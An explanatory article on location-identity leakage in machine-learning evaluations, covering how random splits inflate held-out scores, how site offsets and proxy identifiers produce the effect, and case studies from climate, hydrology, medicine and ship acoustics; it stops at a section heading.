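# Leakage of location identity in machine-learning evaluations and how to guard against it

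## What is location-identity leakage?

Location-identity leakage is an error that arises when researchers test a machine-learning model on records from the same places as its training records. The model can then score well by identifying the place a record comes from and predicting whatever is usual there. Its predictions for those places may be good, but the score does not measure how well it would predict elsewhere.

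Temperature mapping is a simple case. Antarctica has few weather stations, so researchers train models on station readings to estimate daily air temperature from satellite data and terrain. If they test a model on randomly chosen station-days, most of the hundreds or thousands of days recorded at each station remain in the training data. The test then measures accuracy at stations that are also in the training data, whereas almost all of the map covers places without a station. In *Improving performance of spatio-temporal machine learning models using forward feature selection*, Meyer, Reudenbach and colleagues (2018) found that the predictions of Antarctic temperature models accounted for 90% of the variation in temperature when the test days were chosen at random, but 24% when whole stations were left out of training.

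### The parts of a test

Each station-day in this example is one record. The model predicts from inputs called features, here a satellite reading of surface temperature, the height of the sun and the elevation of the ground. The correct answer, here the thermometer reading, is called the label or target. Metadata describe how the record was made, and include the station number, coordinates, instrument and date. Metadata can also be used as features, and researchers often do this without much thought.

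A group is a set of records that share a source, such as one patient's scans or one camera's pictures. A site is a group that corresponds to a place or an institution, such as a weather station, a hospital or a cell on a map. An identifier is a variable that directly specifies the group, such as a station number.

Training adjusts a model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible, but a close match on the training data is little evidence that the model can predict new data. *Cross-validation*, a page in the documentation of the software library scikit-learn, gives the extreme example of a model that merely repeats the labels it has already received. Its score is perfect, but it can't predict anything new. This is overfitting. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2023) describes an overfit model as one that does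 well on training data and poorly on test data from the same distribution, because it relies in part on patterns that occur in the training data only by chance. Researchers guard against this by keeping some records out of training and measuring the model's performance on them, which is called the held-out score.

That safeguard does not catch location identity. If a model has in effect stored the average temperature of each station, it has learned a real pattern, because a station that is cold on the training days is also cold on the test days. The held-out score is therefore high for a sound reason, but that reason doesn't apply to places without a station, for which the model has no stored average.

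Most studies use k-fold cross-validation, which makes better use of scarce data than a single train-test split. The researcher divides the records into k equal parts, or folds, often five or ten, trains on all but one, and tests on the one left out. The researcher repeats this until every fold has served as the test set, then reports the average score. The standard method assigns records to folds at random, which is called a random split. According to the manual for CAST, a software package for spatial models, every fold then holds records from every known location, so the score cannot measure how the model performs elsewhere. A grouped split keeps all records from a group together in either the training set or the test set. Its strictest form is leave-one-site-out, in which each site in turn is the whole test set.

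Repeating a random split many times does not remove the leakage. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, a tutorial for biomedical researchers, warn that the repeated scores may agree closely because the same group-specific signals are present in both the training and test data every time. Such agreement does not show how well the model would perform at new locations.

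### R² and AUC

Two scores recur throughout this subject. For labels that are quantities, such as temperature, the usual one is R², the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is a label, ŷ is the model's prediction for it, and ȳ is the average label in the test data. The fraction compares the model's squared errors with those from always guessing that average. Perfect predictions get a score of 1, always guessing the average gets 0, and anything worse gets a negative score.

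Suppose a station records −10, −20 and −30 °C on three days. The average is −20, and guessing it every time produces squared errors that add up to 200. A model that predicts −12, −20 and −28 has squared errors of 8 in total, and its R² is 0.96. Now take a model that follows the ups and downs exactly but is 15 degrees too warm throughout. Its squared errors come to 675, and its R² is about −2.4. This is a common way to fail at a new site: the model has the daily pattern right and the local level wrong. (Some papers use the name R² for the squared correlation between predictions and labels, which ignores a constant error and cannot fall below zero.)

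For yes-or-no labels, such as whether a patient has pneumonia, the usual measure is AUC, the area under a curve that plots true alarms against false ones. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* explains it as the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUC depends only on the order of the cases, so if one hospital treats far sicker patients than another, a model can raise its AUC by ranking all of that hospital's patients higher, without any information about the individual patients.

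### Leakage through columns and through rows

Location-identity leakage is a kind of data leakage. In *Leakage in data mining* (2012), the starting point for most later work, Kaufman and colleagues defined leakage as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". UCSB Library's teaching page *Data leakage* defines it more plainly as training with information that would not be available at the time of prediction. Whether something counts as leakage depends on when the prediction takes place, for which population, and for what use, as Baygin and colleagues stress.

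Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews from 17 scientific fields that together had found leakage in 294 papers. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. These totals cover every kind of leakage, so they do not measure how common location-identity leakage is. Eleven entries on the list name dependence between training and test data, the category that includes shared sites. One of them is a review of satellite imaging that found this fault in all 17 papers.

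Kaufman and colleagues distinguished illegitimate features from illegitimate training examples, and both *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) and *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) repeat this distinction. In a table of data, features are the columns and training examples are the rows.

A column leaks when it contains information that the model will not have in practice. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure using features that included whether the patient took blood-pressure drugs. A new patient without a diagnosis would not be taking them.

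Information leaks between rows when related records fall in both the training and test sets. Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues demonstrated this in *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023), using brain scans from a project that had recruited many twins and siblings. They predicted psychological test scores from patterns of brain activity, once with families split across folds and once with each family kept in a single fold. Siblings have similar brains and often similar scores, so training on one sibling helps a model predict another's score. Accuracy was higher overall when families were split across folds.

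Location identity leaks when the inputs reveal which rows come from the same location and that location appears in both the training and test data. A station number, for example, contains no weather information, but a model can learn the usual temperatures at station 12 from training rows and use them to predict test rows from the same station. If all of station 12's rows are in the test data, the model cannot learn that link. Having rows from the same station in both sets also helps the model little if no column, or combination of columns, reveals which rows belong together. Exact coordinates are a partial exception because a model can apply what it learned at one location to a nearby one that is absent from the training data, which is sometimes appropriate.

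The mechanism is easy to see in models that keep the site's contribution in a separate term. *BRUCE (Bayesian Rio Urban Climate Estimator)* (2026), a model of air temperature in Rio de Janeiro, includes an adjustment for each station. When its developers tested it on regions they had left out, they could not add the adjustment for a left-out station, because the training data contained nothing from which to estimate one. *PeakWeather* (2025), a collection of Swiss station data, has the same limitation with station embeddings, which are lists of numbers learned for each station, because a new station has none. A large neural network or an ensemble of decision trees can learn the same information from its ordinary inputs, and then there is no separate term to inspect or remove.

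The identifier can also be a combination of columns. *Methodological Pitfalls in Predicting Ship Turnaround Time at Brazilian Ports* (2026) describes data in which port, berth and mooring date together nearly determine the outcome. After a random split of the rows, 97% of the test berthings had a combination that also appeared in the training data. The columns that define the groups may be lost when researchers merge their source tables, which makes the overlap harder to notice. A variable or combination of variables that reveals the group without naming it is called a proxy identifier.

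### Errors that resemble it

Target leakage occurs when a feature contains the label or something that follows from it, as with the blood-pressure drugs. Such a feature raises the score at every site, including sites not seen in training, so a grouped split will not expose it. Terminology varies, and Sasse and colleagues call this feature-to-target leakage, reserving "target leakage" for procedures that need the label to make the prediction.

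Duplicate records are an extreme form of shared rows, and a researcher can find and delete them. Location identity still leaks after they are deleted, because all of a station's other days remain in the training data.

Leakage from the future happens when a model receives information recorded after the moment of prediction. Lasko and colleagues give the example of a model for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, whose training records for healthy patients run to the end of the hospital stay. Patients usually come off a ventilator shortly before discharge, so a record of this tells the model that no sepsis occurred. A time limit on the features prevents this error but not location leakage, because the same hospitals can still be on both sides of the split between training and test data. Lasko and colleagues also describe a leak more closely related to location. Researchers gather mostly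 positive cases from one source and mostly negative cases from another, then number the patients source by source. If the mostly positive source is numbered first, a low patient number predicts disease. Each patient is on only one side of the split, but both sources are on both sides, and the leak comes from the source.

In privacy research, "location leakage" means disclosing where a person is or has been, for instance through a phone app. The error described here is unrelated and can occur in entirely public data.

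### Known-site and new-site claims

A score from a random split is not wrong in itself. The 90% in the Antarctic example is a fair estimate of how well the model fills in missing days at stations in its training data. A known-site claim is that a model works on further records from sites in the training data, while a new-site claim is that it works at sites that are not in the training data. A score is inflated only relative to a claim, so the same number can be sound for a known-site claim and badly misleading for a new-site one.

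Kapoor and Narayanan count dependence between training and test data as leakage unless the scientific claim concerns a distribution with the same dependence. Their example is a study that trained and tested on tissue images from the same patients, although its claim was about detecting gene mutations in new patients. Baygin and colleagues apply the rule to hospitals. A split that mixes sites can be appropriate when the model will serve the same mixture of established hospitals, but it cannot support a claim about a hospital outside the data.

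A careful study may test both claims, as Meyer, Katurji and colleagues (2019) did for *AntAir*, a dataset of daily Antarctic temperatures on a one-kilometre grid. Both mattered because the grid covers the whole continent and was meant to extend into later years. They used about 142,000 daily records from 70 stations. For five years kept out of training, at stations that were in the training data, R² was 0.91 and the typical error 5.1 °C. When they left out each station in turn, R² averaged 0.78 and the typical error 5.8 °C. They had chosen the model's features by testing on left-out stations, which is probably part of the reason the drop is so much smaller than in the 2018 paper.

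The 0.78 is an average of separate R² values, one for each station. Temperatures at one station vary less than temperatures across a continent, so the same error in degrees produces a lower R². Pooling all left-out stations into one calculation gives the same model an R² of 0.89. Two papers that report R² "at new stations" may therefore differ by 0.1 or more only because they calculate it differently.

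Part of the drop in score at new sites can come from those sites being harder to predict, rather than from leakage. PeakWeather kept 20 weather stations and 20 rain gauges out of training and reported forecast scores separately for familiar and unfamiliar stations. Several of the forecasting methods it compared had not trained on any of the stations, yet their scores still differed between the two sets. The result therefore depends on which stations the researcher leaves out, and this is a serious limit when there are few sites. Leaving out each of three hospitals in turn gives three useful experiments, as Baygin and colleagues remark, but it cannot characterise hospitals in general.

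## How does knowing the location raise a held-out score?

A model gains more from recognising a site when differences between sites account for a larger share of the variation in the labels. A model that predicts one constant per site is enough to calculate this gain.

### The site-offset model

Write each label as a sum:

y = f(x) + b(site) + noise

Here f(x) is the part of the label that depends on the features in the same way at every site. The offset, b(site), is the constant amount by which a site's labels lie above or below f(x). The noise varies from record to record, and no model can predict it. For air temperature, f might capture the change with the sun's height, the offset might be −8 degrees at a station in a cold hollow, and the noise would be passing weather. With yes-or-no labels, such as a diagnosis, a hospital's share of positive cases serves as the offset.

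The variance of each part is its average squared distance from its own mean. If the parts are unrelated, their variances add up:

var(y) = var(f) + var(b) + var(noise)

In this example, var(f) = 20, var(b) = 60 and var(noise) = 20, so var(y) = 100. The model has f exactly right, and the offsets average zero across sites. Its errors therefore come only from the offset and the noise, and R² = 1 − var(errors)/var(y).

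Under a random split, with the station number among the features, the model has n training records from the same site as each test record. Subtracting f(x) from their labels leaves the offset plus noise. The average of these n remainders is an estimate of the offset, and it is wrong by the average of n noise values, which has variance var(noise)/n. The test record adds noise of its own, so

R² = 1 − var(noise)(1 + 1/n) / var(y)

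With 50 training records per site this is 1 − 20.4/100, or about 0.80.

At a new site there are no records from which to estimate the offset, and the best guess is the average offset, zero. The model predicts f(x) and is wrong by the whole offset plus the noise:

R² = 1 − (var(b) + var(noise)) / var(y) = var(f) / var(y)

This comes to 0.20. The model's f is exactly right in both tests, so the extra 0.60 under the random split comes entirely from offsets that the model has only for the training sites.

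A model that relies on an identifier can also do worse than guess zero, by giving the new site the offset of some training site. If the two sites have nothing to do with each other, the error is the difference between two unrelated offsets, which has variance 2·var(b), plus the noise:

R² = 1 − (2·var(b) + var(noise)(1 + 1/n)) / var(y)

The score is 1 − 140.4/100, or about −0.40, which is worse than always guessing the average label. A small example shows why the offset's share of the error doubles. Suppose the new station is 8 degrees colder than f(x). With no offset, the model is wrong by 8 degrees, a squared error of 64. If it uses the offset of a station that is 8 degrees warmer than f(x), it is wrong by 16 degrees, a squared error of 256. If it uses the offset of a station that is equally cold, the error is zero. The average of 256 and 0 is 128, twice the squared error with no offset.

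In the worked example, the identifier adds 0.60 at known sites and takes away 0.60 at new ones, and a random split measures only the gain.

A real model must also estimate f from limited data. Zhang, Do and Lee (2026), in *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models*, prove that for a linear model with site offsets, the squared error at a new site is the sum of the error in estimating f, the variance between sites and the noise. Better modelling can reduce only the error in f. The variance between sites remains for any model that has no information about the new site.

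### How a decision tree isolates a site

Decision trees, and the methods that combine many of them, find the offsets on their own when a feature separates the sites.

scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, a chapter of the library's user guide, sets out the procedure. For each feature, the program sorts the values in the training data and tries a threshold midway between each pair of neighbouring values. It keeps the feature and threshold that leave the labels on each side closest to their own average, then repeats the search within each side until it reaches a stopping rule. In each final region, called a leaf, the tree predicts the average label of the training records there.

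Suppose four stations lie at longitudes 10, 20, 30 and 40, with average temperatures of −5, −25, −8 and −30 °C and equal numbers of records. If longitude is the only feature, a decision tree reduces the squared error most by splitting first at 35, which separates the coldest station from the rest. It then splits at 15 and finally at 25. Each region now holds one station, and the tree predicts that station's average temperature. If the feature is instead a station number from 1 to 4, splits at 3.5, 1.5 and 2.5 separate the stations in the same way. Given both coordinates, the tree divides the map into rectangles, and it can then split each rectangle further by the height of the sun or the satellite reading.

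Such a tree still gives a prediction for a station that was not in training. A station at longitude 38 falls in the region of the training station at 40, so the prediction is −30 °C. A station at longitude 90 gets the same prediction because the outermost region has no far edge. The scikit-learn guide warns that trees extrapolate poorly for this reason. Likewise, a new station numbered 57 lies above the highest threshold and gets the average of station 4. The tree has applied the offset of an arbitrary site to the new one, which is how the R² of −0.40 arises.

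Some software treats station numbers as unordered categories and sorts them into two sets at each split, so it needs a rule for categories that were absent from training. *Random Forests, Decision Trees, and Categorical Predictors* (Au, 2017) examined two widely used programs for random forests, which average many trees grown on random samples of the records and features. Both programs treated the average label of an absent category as zero. The absent category therefore always went to the branch with the lower predictions if all the training labels were positive, and to the branch with the higher predictions if they were all negative. For stations that are always below freezing, converting the labels from Celsius to kelvin would thus move every unseen station from the warmer branch to the colder one.

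Other conventions do less damage. Some programs stop at the node where the category is unknown and predict the average there, which pools several training sites and so comes closer to guessing an offset of zero. Others send the record down both branches and take a weighted average, or follow the larger branch. Averaging over many trees helps in the same way when different trees use offsets from different sites. Averaging offsets from five unrelated sites reduces the 2·var(b) in the formula to 1.2·var(b) and raises R² in the worked example from −0.40 to about 0.08, which is still below the 0.20 of a model without any identifier.

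Maps made from such models can show the splits. In *Importance of spatial predictor variable selection in machine learning applications*, Meyer, Reudenbach and colleagues (2019) trained random forests to classify land cover around a forest near Marburg, Germany, using an aerial image, terrain data and coordinates. Latitude, longitude and elevation ranked as the most important features. The resulting map had a straight boundary between beech forest and grassland that did not exist in the image, and it labelled parts of some low-lying fields as water.

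The same study comes close to a direct test of whether location features can hurt. The scores are kappa values, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match. A model that used only latitude, longitude, elevation and the direction of the slope scored above 0.99 under a random split but 0.14 on blocks of the map left out of training. A model that used the image and the steepness of the slope scored 0.56 on the left-out blocks. The loss is large when location replaces features that hold everywhere. Adding the coordinates to the full set of features did much less harm, with a kappa of 0.55, probably because the trees could still use the image. Choosing features by their scores in new places is itself a remedy, which a later section covers.

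### Embeddings in neural networks

Neural networks usually handle identifiers with an embedding, a table with one row of learned numbers for each site. Sigrist (2023), in *A Comparison of Machine Learning Methods for Data with High-Cardinality Categorical Variables*, describes this as a frequent solution for categories with many values. For a record from station 12, the network uses row 12 along with the other inputs, and training updates both that row and the weights that all stations share. Only records from station 12 change row 12, so over time the row comes to hold whatever sets that station apart. If each row is a single number added to the network's output, training moves it towards the station's average remainder after subtracting f(x), which is the estimate of the offset in the formula above. Longer rows can also store differences in how a site responds to the features, such as a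 sharper contrast between day and night.

Site embeddings can improve forecasts at known sites. In *Taming Local Effects in Graph-based Spatiotemporal Forecasting*, Cini, Marisca and colleagues (2023) added embeddings to a network that forecasts traffic at fixed road sensors, and the average error fell from 3.35 to 3.07 on one standard dataset and from 1.72 to 1.58 on another. The gain is modest compared with that in the worked example, probably because the network also receives each sensor's latest readings, which already show much of its usual level. The survey *Graph Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2023) notes that embeddings dominate such tasks, where the set of sites is fixed.

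A new site has no trained row. If the software uses the table's initial values, which are typically random, the network receives an arbitrary site description and its output may be badly off. One solution is to collect some records at the new site and fit only its row, keeping the shared weights fixed. Cini and colleagues found that a fairly small number of observations was enough. *On the Regularization of Learnable Embeddings for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) uses the same procedure as a test across four road networks: it trains on three, then resets the embeddings and refits them on the fourth. These results support a claim about new sites that can supply some labels first, which is weaker than a claim about sites with none.

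The alternative is to keep the offset as a separate term whose size depends on the evidence for it. Simchoni and Rosset (2022), in *Integrating Random Effects in Deep Neural Networks*, fit f with a neural network and estimate each site's offset as

b̂ = w × (average label at the site − average f(x) at the site), with w = n·var(b) / (var(noise) + n·var(b))

The weight w is 0 when a site has no records and approaches 1 as the number of records grows. In the worked example it is 0.75 for one record and 0.99 for 50. With no records, the prediction is f(x) alone, which gives the R² of 0.20. By the same formula, a single labelled record from a new site raises the expected R² to 0.65, and five raise it to 0.76.

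### Neighbouring sites

So far the offsets have been unrelated, but two stations in the same valley tend to have similar temperatures. Because nearby places tend to be alike, a pattern called spatial autocorrelation, coordinates can help even at a site absent from the training data.

Let r be the correlation between the new site's offset and the borrowed one. The variance of the difference between the two is then 2·var(b)(1 − r), and the formula becomes

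R² = 1 − (2·var(b)(1 − r) + var(noise)(1 + 1/n)) / var(y)

This is −0.40 again when r = 0 and about 0.68 when r = 0.9. Borrowing an offset does as well as using none when r is about 0.5.

The correlation usually falls with distance. A common assumption, which Simchoni and Rosset use for spatial data, is r = exp(−d²/2l²), where d is the distance and l is a length that the method estimates from the data. If l is 100 km, copying the offset of the nearest training station gives an R² of about 0.65 for a station 50 km away and about −0.24 for one 200 km away. Copying stops helping at about 118 km. A method that estimates l can reduce the borrowed offset as the distance grows, until it predicts from f(x) alone for remote places. An ordinary tree copies the neighbour's average in full at any distance.

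Because neighbours are alike, keeping each site's records together does not always separate the training and test data. In the chapter *Spatial cross-validation for GeoAI*, Sun, Hu and colleagues write that a model trained on nearby places has in effect "peeked" at the test data. They predict the rate of domestic violence in 2,146 small census areas of Chicago from 19 social and demographic features. Each area appears only once, so no area can be in both the training and test data. R² was still higher under a random split (0.595) than under four splits that separated training and test areas on the map (0.544 to 0.567). Neighbouring areas had very similar rates, but the gap is small, probably because the features did not include coordinates and already explained much of the similarity.

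### When location adds nothing

The gain of the random-split score over the new-site score is

(var(b) − var(noise)/n) / var(y)

Knowing the location adds almost nothing to the score when the offsets are close to zero. Zhang and colleagues analysed 53,561 intensive-care stays at 206 American hospitals. Differences between hospitals accounted for about 3% of the variance in the logarithm of length of stay, so a model could gain only about 0.03 in R² from recognising the hospital. For their test, they chose hospitals with unusual averages, where the share was far higher. The gain can be slightly negative if the offsets are small and a site has so few records that their average is mostly noise, which is why the weight w is useful.

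The choice of label also changes the size of the offsets. In *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models* (2026), adding static covariates, which stay constant for each place, somewhat improved predictions of how many customers lost power in a county. This is probably because these features identify the county, and a populous county has more customers who can lose power in any storm. Predicting instead the percentage of customers who lose power removes much of that offset.

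Knowing the location also does not raise the held-out score when each site has a single record and is no more similar to its neighbours than to distant sites. A random split then puts each site on one side only, so it is already a grouped split.

Large offsets also raise the score little when no input reveals the site. In *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings*, Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023) simulated data in which groups of records differed both in their average label and in the effect of one feature. They fitted linear models and random forests to five features and compared the error under random and grouped five-fold cross-validation. When every feature varied freely from record to record, the two error estimates nearly agreed with 10 groups and showed no notable difference with 50. When one feature was constant within each group, the random split often gave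 a considerably smaller error, although the groups were generated in the same way, because the constant feature had become a proxy identifier. This gap also narrowed with 50 groups, probably because the values of a single feature lie closer together when there are more groups and are harder for a model to separate.

### More records per site

A natural response to a doubtful score is to collect more data, but more records from the same sites help only the known-site score. The formulas give these values for the worked example:

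| Training records per site | Known site, own offset | New site, no offset | New site, offset of an unrelated site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.20 | −0.44 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| 500 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.40 |

As n grows, the known-site score rises quickly and then levels off at 0.80, the limit set by noise. The score for a new site without an offset stays constant because its formula does not include n.

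Zhang and colleagues found the same thing in simulations where the model also had to estimate f. They set the noise variance at 1 and the offset variance at 4, so the squared error at a new site could not fall below 5 on average. With 10 training sites, going from 20 to 100 records per site lowered the error of their model with site offsets only from 5.47 to 5.45. With 20 records per site, going from 10 to 50 sites lowered it from 5.45 to 5.05. Most of the difference arises because the model has to estimate the overall level of its predictions from the training sites. The average of 10 offsets with variance 4 has a variance of 4/10, or 0.4, compared with 0.08 for 50 offsets.

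The number of sites also limits how precisely a researcher can measure the new-site score. If the test set has 10 new sites and the offsets follow a normal distribution, the average squared offset varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 45% of its expected value. In the worked example, the R² of 0.20 would therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.27, even with thousands of records at every site. Scores from repeated random splits of the same data, by contrast, might agree to the second decimal place.

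## Which variables reveal the location?

A model can apply a site's offset only if its inputs distinguish that site from the others. Researchers usually delete explicit identifiers before training, but coordinates, static covariates, traces of how an institution keeps its records, and the content of an image or recording can also reveal the site. These often stay in the data because they look like ordinary inputs.

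### Identifiers and coordinates

Explicit identifiers include station numbers, hospital names, ship registration numbers and device serial numbers. They are easy to find, since each normally has its own column. Coordinates identify a site just as exactly and also show which sites are close together.

Converting coordinates into another form rarely hides the site. *AlphaEarth Foundations* (2025), which describes a Google DeepMind model that summarises satellite images, includes a baseline that predicts from only the sine and cosine of latitude and of longitude. The conversion removes the jump between 180° east and 180° west, but the four numbers still give the exact position. Rounding latitude and longitude to whole degrees leaves 64,800 cells across the globe, so most of a few hundred scattered stations will each have their own cell.

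Location encoders are neural networks that turn a latitude and longitude into an embedding. Many learn to match a place's embedding to photographs or satellite images of it, and researchers then use the embeddings as features. In *X Marks the Spot*, Wei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to convert such embeddings back into coordinates and tested it on a million points on land. For two of the three encoders, SatCLIP and TTE, more than 99% of the recovered points lay within a kilometre of the true ones. For the third, GeoCLIP, 68% did, and the share rose to 99.9% after they refined each estimate using the encoder itself. A table with 256 columns of unlabelled embedding values can therefore reveal most of its locations to within a kilometre.

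### How few static covariates are enough

The combination of a few static covariates, such as elevation and tree cover, is usually unique to a site. Telling 500 stations apart takes at least nine yes-or-no distinctions, or bits, because eight bits separate only 2⁸ = 256 stations and nine separate 2⁹ = 512. In a decision tree, nine splits in a row would be enough to reach any one station.

Real covariates need somewhat more than the minimum, because two stations can share a value by chance. Among 500 stations there are 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs. If elevation in whole metres takes 1,000 equally common values, about 125 pairs share an elevation, and roughly 60% of the stations have a unique one. Adding tree cover in whole percent, with about 100 equally common values, raises the number of combinations to 100,000 and leaves about one pair of stations identical.

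Values are never equally common, since stations cluster in valleys and many have no trees at all. Suppose that, because of this clustering, elevation distinguishes stations only as well as 200 equally common values would, and tree cover only as well as 20. Together they give 4,000 combinations, and about 31 pairs of stations are expected to match on both. Adding a third covariate equivalent to 50 values, such as average yearly rainfall, reduces the expected number of matching pairs to 0.6. A covariate closely related to the first two would reduce it by less, but many environmental datasets have ten or twenty static columns.

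Deleting the station number therefore leaves the station's identity in the other columns. Rounding the covariates or choosing coarser categories removes some of this information, but the remaining columns can make up for the loss. In *On the challenges of global entity-aware deep learning models* (2024), Heudorfer, Liesch and Broda predicted groundwater levels at 108 German wells from the weather and 18 static covariates. They chose a soil map with 23 categories over one with more than 550, because so few wells would rarely have shared a category on the finer map.

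They then checked how the model used the covariates by replacing all 18 with random whole numbers from 0 to 9, drawn once for each well. These numbers contain no information about soil or climate, but four of them would be enough to distinguish almost all the wells. The test covered later years at the same wells and used a score similar to R². The model scored 0.821 with the real covariates, 0.822 with the random numbers, and 0.735 with weather inputs alone. The whole gain from the covariates at known wells could therefore come from telling the wells apart.

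Another test left out a tenth of the wells at a time. A coding error affected the original results, and the *Corrigendum* (2025) gives corrected scores of 0.711 with the real covariates, 0.687 with the random numbers and 0.732 with weather alone. At new wells, the model did slightly better with the real covariates than with random numbers, but best with neither. With only 108 wells, a network has few examples of how soil or geology affects groundwater, so a larger dataset might give a different result.

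Heudorfer, Gupta and Loritz, in *Are Deep Learning Models in Hydrology Entity Aware?* (2025), predicted flow in 531 American river basins. Static covariates clearly improved predictions at basins in the training data, but most of the advantage disappeared at basins left out of it. They also tried covariates that require no map, using the average and spread of each basin's own weather inputs. At basins in the training data, these did nearly as well as 27 measurements of the landscape. Any average over a site's records is constant for that site, so it is a static covariate and can act as a proxy identifier.

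### Traces of record-keeping

Institutions differ in how they record the same facts. In an earlier example, a dataset numbered its patients source by source, so a low number pointed to a particular source. File names, image dimensions, row order and the number of decimal places can also reveal the source. If one network of weather stations reports whole degrees and another reports tenths, a reading of 14.3 must come from the second.

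Lasko and colleagues describe several differences in hospital records that can reveal the location. Two hospitals may use the same international system of codes for laboratory tests but choose different codes for equivalent tests, or report results in different units. They also differ in which tests doctors order and when, and therefore in which fields are empty. Ten fields that are either always filled or always empty at a given hospital could distinguish up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 hospitals.

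Empty fields are hard to remove without losing information about the patient. Doctors often order a test because they suspect something is wrong, so the presence of a result is itself a sign of illness. Filling the gaps with average values would remove that sign too, and would leave the site-specific habits in the other columns.

### Recordings and images

Sensor readings can reveal where they were recorded, even if the table has no other columns. In *To Share or Not to Share*, Papst, Stricker and colleagues (2022) trained a model to estimate the local weather from a year of readings from each of three kinds of sensor, then searched public weather records for the place that best matched the estimates. On average, they located an ozone sensor to within about 6 km, solar panels to within 14 km, and a cow with an activity tracker in its stomach to within 20 km. A model in a leaky test has an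 easier task, because it only has to match a test record to training records from the same sensor.

Images have the same property. Networks can tell hospitals apart from chest X-rays and from tissue slides, as the section on medical data describes.

In the most detailed case, the groups are ships rather than sites. Researchers train models to recognise a ship's type, such as tanker or tug, from underwater sound. Several public datasets for this task come from the same hydrophones (underwater microphones) off Canada's west coast. In *UniqueShip*, Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026) tested two of these datasets, DeepShip and VTUAD. They trained an image-recognition network called Swin to name the ship's type from mel spectrograms, which are pictures of how loud each pitch is over time. They compared a random split, in which the training and test data share ships, with a split that grouped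 recordings by ship and background noise by day.

Accuracy on DeepShip was 0.710 when the training and test sets shared ships and 0.588 when they did not. On VTUAD, the corresponding figures were 0.888 and 0.416. The split published with VTUAD gave an accuracy of 0.893, so users who followed it would have reported a figure close to the inflated 0.888.

The VTUAD split gap of 0.47 probably has several causes. VTUAD's random split puts neighbouring one-second segments of the same passage in both the training and test sets, so the model could match the sea noise of a particular minute as well as the ship. VTUAD also has only 93 ships, five of them tankers, so a model trained with some ships left out has few ships of each type to learn from. DeepShip has 265 ships and its split kept whole audio files together, so its gap of 0.12 is the better estimate of how much recognising the ship contributes.

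A larger dataset, also called UniqueShip, contains 2,460 hours of sound from 4,218 ships. On a subset with equal amounts of each of five sound types, Swin scored 0.826 when the training and test sets shared ships and 0.665 when they did not. The leak also changed which network looked best. ViT came first with 0.837 when ships were shared, but scored 0.650, behind Swin, when they were separate. Doubling the number of ships at a fixed amount of sound raised accuracy by about 2.5 points, whereas doubling the amount of sound raised it by only about 1 point.

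Some leakage may remain in the grouped split because it groups the ship recordings by ship but not by day. Recordings of two ships made on the same day can be on opposite sides of the split and share that day's background noise.

### The ship number as a feature

Hashemi and colleagues also trained a second model to predict, from metadata alone, whether Swin had classified a clip correctly. They used 122,878 clips from their tests of Swin with separate ships, in which it had named the type correctly 61.7% of the time. The metadata came from the radio messages that ships broadcast, and included speed, length, distance from the hydrophone, and draught (the depth of the hull below the waterline). The baseline accuracy is 0.617, which the second model would get by always predicting that Swin was right.

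Some ships are consistently easy to classify and others consistently hard. These differences are the offsets of the previous section, and a model that can recognise the ship can store them. The authors tested the second model with shared and with separate ships, each time with and without the ship number as a feature:

| Other metadata | With ship number, shared ships | With ship number, separate ships | Without ship number, separate ships |
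|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.783 | 0.617 | 0.617 |
| Speed | 0.784 | 0.617 | 0.627 |
| Length | 0.763 | 0.617 | 0.678 |
| Length and speed | 0.785 | 0.617 | 0.725 |
| All | 0.802 | 0.623 | 0.766 |

With shared ships, the ship number raises accuracy to between 0.763 and 0.802 whichever other features accompany it. With separate ships, the same models are at or barely above the baseline. In the last row, the model scores 0.802 on shared ships with the ship number and 0.766 without it, so a researcher who tested only on shared ships would include it. On new ships, the model with the ship number scores 0.623 and the one without it 0.766. The ship number displaced length, speed and the other features that do apply to new ships, probably because the trees in this model gained little from those features once they had the ship number.

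Without the ship number, the scores with shared and separate ships never differ by more than 0.002, even though length, width and draught are static or nearly so and could identify a ship. The counting argument measures only how much identifying information the columns contain, and a model may not use it. Distinguishing about 3,000 ships takes nearly 12 bits, many ships are built to the same standard dimensions, and speed and distance change from one passage to the next. The 108 wells were far easier to separate because 18 constant numbers described each of them. Researchers therefore have to test whether a proxy identifier raises the score in a given dataset.

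### Splitting each variable into a mean and a deviation

Hashemi and colleagues also tried a method that the economist Yair Mundlak described in 1978. It replaces each variable with the group's average and the record's deviation from that average. If a ship passes at 10, 12 and 14 knots, its average is 12 and the deviations are −2, 0 and +2. The model can then respond differently to a ship that is usually fast and to a ship that is going faster than usual.

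Without the ship number, the method raised accuracy from 0.766 to 0.778 when the model had all the other metadata, and by more when it had only a few variables. With distance alone, accuracy on separate ships rose from 0.617 to 0.678. A ship's usual distance probably reflects its regular route, and therefore the kind of ship it is, which a single distance does not show.

A ship's average distance is constant across its clips, so it could identify the ship. When the comparison between shared and separate ships was repeated to check this, the scores differed by at most 0.003. The gain therefore comes from something that also holds for new ships.

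The paper acknowledges a practical limit, which is that calculating an average requires several records known to belong to the same group. When a hydrophone picks up a ship for the first time, there are no earlier passages to average, and the deviations show only how the ship varied within that one passage. The score of 0.778 therefore applies only to new ships that already have a collection of records. Those records need no labels, so this requirement is easier to meet than fitting an embedding for a new site.

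### Embeddings from satellite images

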